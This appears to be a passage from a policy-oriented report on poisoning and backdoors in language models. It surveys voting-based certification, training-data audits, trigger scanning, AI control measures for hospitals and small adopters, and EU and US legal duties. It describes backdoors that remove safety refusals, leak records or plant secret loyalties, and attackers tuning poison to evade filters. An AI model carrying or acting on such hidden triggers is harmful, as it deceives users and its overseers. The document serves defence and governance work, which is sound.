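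Fine-tuning is more promising, because every voter can start from the same capable base model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the guarantee to models that write text. Text generation is harder to certify than classification because changing one word affects all the words after it. Many changes are also harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker separately calculate how much poisoning it would take to produce a particular harmful output.

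Suppose a bank's AI agent is choosing its next action, and 700 models vote for "transfer", 301 for "request" and none for "delete". An attacker needs 200 poisoned examples to change the action to "request" but about 350 to change it to "delete", since "delete" starts with no votes. A bank that fears only deletion can therefore have a stronger guarantee than one that wants to prevent any change.

Ghitu and Wicker had several fine-tuned models vote on each word of an answer, which guaranteed that certain harmful tool commands could not appear even if an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model has to run for each word, which makes answers slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model saves time but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so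 if the shared base model already has a backdoor, all the voting models have it too.

### Rerunning the training data

Someone who tests a finished model usually doesn't know which phrase an attacker has taught it to respond to. But the attacker normally has to include that phrase in the poisoned documents, so the developer may have it on file. Forethought suggests that companies save all their training data and use it to guide audits after training. For example, they could give the model parts of each stored document, let it continue them, and have another program flag harmful or nonsensical continuations.

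Forethought doesn't estimate how much computing this would take. By a rough calculation, running all the data through the model once would take about a third as much as the original training, because processing a token takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it. Writing the continuations would take additional computing. If the model continues each 1,000-token document at ten points, with 100 tokens each time, it writes as much text as it reads.

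The developer may not need to check all the training data, because one poisoned document can be enough to reveal the trigger. If the dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. Processing that sample would take about 0.3% of the compute used for the original training. In a dataset of 260 million documents, the sample would be 2.6 million, too many for a few people to read but manageable for a program. If the program wrongly flags one document in a thousand, staff would have 2,600 to examine.

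This should work best for a fixed phrase that causes an obvious change. It could easily miss a subtle flaw in code, or a backdoor that activates only when an agent has certain tools. It would probably also miss the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used, since the German answers appeared in ordinary chats rather than in more number lists. It also depends on complete records, because an insider who deletes the poisoned documents after training also deletes the trigger.

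### Does the attacker or the defender have the advantage?

When Anthropic published the finding about 250 poisoned documents, it called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the documents first. The defender can then inspect the whole dataset and the trained model, and adapt to what turns up. The documents also stay in the developer's records, so the developer can check them again with newer detection methods.

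Even a very large dataset can be inspected for poisoned documents if the detector rarely flags clean ones. The detector can miss nearly all of the poison and still expose the attack. Suppose it recognises only 2% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. Among 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about five poisoned ones and 26,000 clean ones. One person checking a flagged document every minute would finish in about 54 working days. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, checking would take more than 20 years. Even with few false alarms, the person checking could still miss the five poisoned documents if they look harmless.

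A better objection is that the defender doesn't always move second, because an attacker who has a copy of the filter can keep rewriting the poisoned data until it passes. Forethought therefore suggests keeping some details of filters and audits secret, though secrecy also stops outsiders from finding the filter's weaknesses.

Many defenders also can't inspect the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that defenders should not assume they will have this data, because an attacker may have deleted the evidence and an outside auditor may never have had access.

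Anthropic's claim seems right for a developer with complete records, a secret filter and a fairly simple backdoor to find. It is much less convincing when each poisoned example looks harmless on its own, and it doesn't apply to customers. Even a well-equipped developer gains little from acting after the attacker if it looks for the poison only once the model has done harm.

### What a small adopter can do

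A clinic or small company that uses someone else's model can control which copy it runs. It can compare the hash of a downloaded model with the hash listed on the publisher's own site, keep that version, and install updates only after testing them. These steps protect against an altered copy but not against a dishonest publisher. Opening new downloads on an isolated computer also limits the damage from malicious code in the accompanying files, which attackers used in the fake OpenAI release.

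An adopter who has the weights can also run a scanner such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. Searching for triggers by other means is difficult even for specialists. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in a few hundred language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and assumed that the defender had the weights and knew what harm to look for. By trying thousands of tokens, they often found a one-word trigger that removed a model's safety refusals, but many other words also removed them, so the planted one didn't stand out. A standard automatic search found general jailbreaks but never the trigger. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply a word disturbs the weights involved in refusing, found the trigger 42% of the time.

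Hughes and colleagues claim that defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's objective. This seems too strong, because the scanner caught most simple backdoors without that knowledge. Still, it makes sense for a small organisation to start from the outcomes it fears. A clinic can list the few errors that would hurt its patients most and test for them on cases like those it sees.

An organization choosing a fine-tuned model can also compare it with the base model it came from. Many of Hughes and colleagues' backdoors had side effects, and scores on one test of truthfulness differed from those after clean fine-tuning by −7.5 to +10 points. A large unexplained difference is a reason to choose another model, though a careful attacker would try to avoid causing one.

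An adopter that fine-tunes its own models has an advantage over the largest developers, because it can check all of its data. One person can read 5,000 examples in about ten working days, or an AI model can rate them all and a person can read the most suspicious. The monitor that Lamerton and Roger tested needed samples of only 100 conversations, but at least 3% of those conversations were poisoned. If only five of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 100 would include one about 10% of the time, so rating them all is worthwhile.

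Since none of these checks is conclusive, the adopter should also limit what a corrupted model could do. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach *AI control*. The adopter treats every model as possibly compromised, gives it narrow tasks, isolates it and monitors its actions. For example, an assistant that summarises referral letters doesn't need internet access or permission to send e-mail. Without either, a backdoor meant to leak patient records has no easy way to do so, whatever triggers it.

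To catch false summaries, which isolation doesn't prevent, Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from several developers to check one another's work. This helps only if the models don't share a base model. A clinic could have a second model check 50 summaries a week. If the first model distorts 1% of its summaries, four weeks of checks have an 87% chance of including at least one distorted summary. A doctor would have to decide which model was right when they disagreed. The clinic should also record which version of the model wrote each summary. If the supplier later discovers a fault, the clinic can find the patients whose treatment it may have affected.

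## Who is responsible for the integrity of training?

A base model's developer chooses the training data and pays to protect it, but much of the harm from a corrupted model falls on users, who usually can't inspect the data or the weights. Suppose checking the data costs the developer $5 million and prevents $20 million of harm on average, a tenth of which the developer would bear through refunds and lost customers. The check is worth four times its cost, but it saves the developer only $2 million, so the developer loses $3 million by doing it. If 1,000 hospitals would bear the other $18 million equally, each would gain by paying an extra $3,000 for a checked model, and their payments would cover the developer's loss. But a hospital that can't tell whether the developer did the check has little reason to pay.

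### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital buys a program that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes. A small company built it by fine-tuning a large developer's base model.

| | What it can check | What it usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Pretraining data, training process, weights | How others fine-tune and use the model |
| Tool maker | Its own fine-tuning data, and the weights if it has them | Pretraining data |
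| Hospital | The tool's answers about its own patients, and its suppliers' documents | Training data and weights |

Goh and colleagues propose a division of labour for such cases. Developers and vendors would document where their data came from and how they filtered it. For example, a company that fine-tunes on patient records would note which hospital systems the records came from and which years they cover. The hospital's security staff would verify these documents and the results of any backdoor tests, while a committee of clinicians would oversee tests of medical performance. If a model fails a check, Goh and colleagues want the hospital to escalate the failure, because it may be a sign of a sophisticated attack. If the hospital quietly rejected the model, it would protect itself, but the tool maker's other customers would still be using it.

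The hospital's staff can confirm that a list of data sources exists, but not that it is complete. The tool maker has much the same problem with the base model, so a false statement by the developer could pass through both companies' paperwork unnoticed. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are also more complex than the roles in the law. For example, the tool maker might buy labelled records from another company and download a public dataset.

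### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers poisoned training data. It calls the company that sells an AI system under its own name the *provider* (the tool maker in this example) and the organisation that uses the system the *deployer* (the hospital). Article 15, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, which would include the base model. Because the article refers to third parties, it doesn't clearly cover a secret loyalty ordered by the developer's own leaders.

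None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses. According to the preamble, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The standard on AI cybersecurity, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers both data and model poisoning but was still a draft in June 2026.

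Some tools will be exempt from the rules even after 2028. A company that has sold at least one unit of a product before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage a tool maker from replacing an outdated base model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Commission can also relax Article 15 for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection, and must specify these cases by August 2027. A separate proposal on medical devices by the European Commission (2025) would change the Act's list of product laws, so the hospital's position could change again.

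Article 15 makes the tool maker responsible for a system whose most important component it didn't train. According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which discusses the original proposal, the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not directly to the model inside it. To help the tool maker comply, Article 25, in the European Commission's current version, requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The July 2026 changes added suppliers of AI models to this rule and introduced fines for breaking it. But the article doesn't specifically require access to training data, and a small company may not be able to negotiate for it.

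Article 53, in the European Commission's version, already requires base-model developers to publish a summary of their training content and to provide information to companies that build on their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, this information must include the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to select it. A description such as "public web pages, filtered for quality" might meet this requirement, but it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among those pages.

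Developers must also protect a model and its physical infrastructure if the Act considers the model a "systemic risk" because of its unusual capabilities and reach. This duty has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. But it requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, and doesn't mention poisoning.

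Developers of free, open models are exempt from the duty to inform other companies unless the models pose a systemic risk. Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules often lead health-care organisations to use models they can run on their own computers. A hospital that does this to protect its patients' privacy may therefore depend on a developer that owes it very little information, although the hospital does get the model's weights and can scan them.

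The hospital, as the deployer, will have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and report risks. They must also keep logs for at least six months. Six months is probably too short, since Abtahi and colleagues expect some poisoned medical models to go unnoticed for more than a year. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to identify the affected patients.

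If the hospital makes a "substantial modification" to the tool, perhaps by fine-tuning it on its own notes, it becomes the provider and takes over the tool maker's duties. The same happens if it turns a general chatbot into a high-risk diagnostic tool. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing. A chatbot company can avoid these requirements by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

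### What American law requires

In the United States, the tool maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its program as a medical device. Section 524B of the main US law on medical devices covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since March 2023, it has required companies to include cybersecurity information in their applications, including a list of the device's software components, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for medical-equipment specialists. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, explains that the list shows where the components came from. The list could show that the tool contains a particular base model, but not what data trained that model. Section 524B doesn't mention training data.

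The FDA (2026) published more detailed recommendations on device cybersecurity in February, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that companies don't have to follow them. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 lists poisoning among seven examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber. It was still a draft in August 2026. Blue Goat Cyber interprets it as covering products built on another company's base model, as in this example.

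Non-binding advice can still influence companies because they want the FDA's permission. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. The FDA has even asked about products whose only connection is a USB port. A tool maker that can't say where its training data came from may therefore have trouble getting its product approved, although no statute specifically requires it to keep such records. A program that only drafts letters or summarises notes may not count as a medical device, so the FDA might never ask its maker these questions.

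### Voluntary guidance

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes defences but doesn't require anyone to use them. The law firm Lewis Silkin, drawing on an earlier edition, advised businesses to know where training data came from, because the datasets are too large for people to monitor and no defence is guaranteed to work.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice on protecting AI data. They recommended tracking the data's origin, checking hashes and using digital signatures to authenticate changes. The advice isn't binding either, but a hospital can make parts of it binding by writing them into its contract with the tool maker. Such contract terms matter more in the United States, where the AI Act's rule on written agreements doesn't apply.

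### Proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne think companies can't defend themselves against foreign intelligence services without help, so they recommend four government programmes.

The most ambitious proposal is to stage practice attacks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while security firms would receive some access and try to corrupt models on separate test computers. The precedent is a 1997 military exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose weak defences in US networks. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and could become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne don't know how to include the poisoning of pretraining data, because later training might remove the effect. The exercises might therefore omit the method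 available to the most attackers.

They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the middle one against about 100 people with up to $10 million and a year to work, and the highest against 1,000 people with almost $1 billion and several years. A hospital could ask which level its supplier's base model meets, which would be easier than judging the defences itself.

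Banerjee and Aarne's third proposal is a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks. Companies may worry that sharing details of poisoned data with competitors would violate competition law, so Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for it. Someone would have to pass warnings on to tool makers and hospitals, which aren't on their list of members, because a tool maker may have used the same poisoned dataset.

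Finally, government research agencies would hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting corrupted models, securing the computers used for training, and safely using models that nobody fully trusts. This research would help with problems that rules can't solve yet, but developers wouldn't have to adopt the results.

Dillingham and colleagues object to leaving the testing to agencies under the president's control. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or an AI company, but less reason to look for loyalty to the president or other senior officials. They also have influence over developers. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. A company hoping to win contracts might even favour officials without being asked.

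Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create an independent team with legal authority to test the models the government uses. They think developers might welcome this, because a company under pressure to add a secret loyalty could reply that the testers would find it. That reply is convincing only if the team can inspect weights and training data, since auditors who could only query models have mostly failed to find hidden goals.

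### The case against more rules

Rules that require records and audits cost small companies proportionally more. If compliance costs €500,000 a year, a company with €1 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with €5 million spends 10%. Some small tool makers would leave the market, and hospitals would have fewer suppliers to choose from. More hospitals might then depend on the same model and all be affected if it fails.

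The European Union accepted part of this objection when it postponed its rules. The preamble to the July 2026 regulation describes compliance as more burdensome than expected, and the regulation extends some of the concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. But an attacker can poison a small company's data as easily as a large company's, so exempting them leaves small companies' patients exposed. It seems better to put the most expensive duties on base-model developers, who control most of the data and can spread the cost over many customers.

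Vague or unverifiable rules are a more serious problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is an attempt to connect the law's terms with those of machine-learning research. Without an agreed standard, a tool maker can't be sure what counts as an "appropriate" defence against poisoning. If inspectors can't check compliance, honest companies pay for protection that dishonest competitors can falsely claim to have.

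This objection is much stronger for some duties than for others.

| Duty | Could an outside inspector check it now? |
|---|---|
| Run the approved weights | Yes, by comparing hashes, with trusted access to the computers running the model |
| Have two people approve each change | Mostly, by reading protected logs and attempting unauthorised changes |
| Filter out known kinds of poison | Yes, by planting test examples |
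| Record where the data came from | Partly, by tracing a sample back to its sources |
| Train only on the recorded data | Not reliably for a large model |
| Supply a model without backdoors | No |

If an inspector traces 300 randomly chosen documents to their recorded sources and finds no errors, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong. In a dataset of 260 million documents, up to 2.6 million records could still be wrong, and an attacker may need only 250 documents. The inspector also can't sample documents that the developer left out of the records. Checking that the developer used nothing else would require repeating parts of the training, which doesn't yet reliably produce the same weights.

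Regulators could therefore enforce rules about approvals, filters, records and the weights in use, but not a rule that a model must be free of backdoors. A developer could follow every enforceable rule and still release a poisoned model. But the rules would make some attacks harder, especially attacks by insiders. They would also help the hospital after someone discovers an attack, because the developer could tell the tool maker, which could warn its customers.
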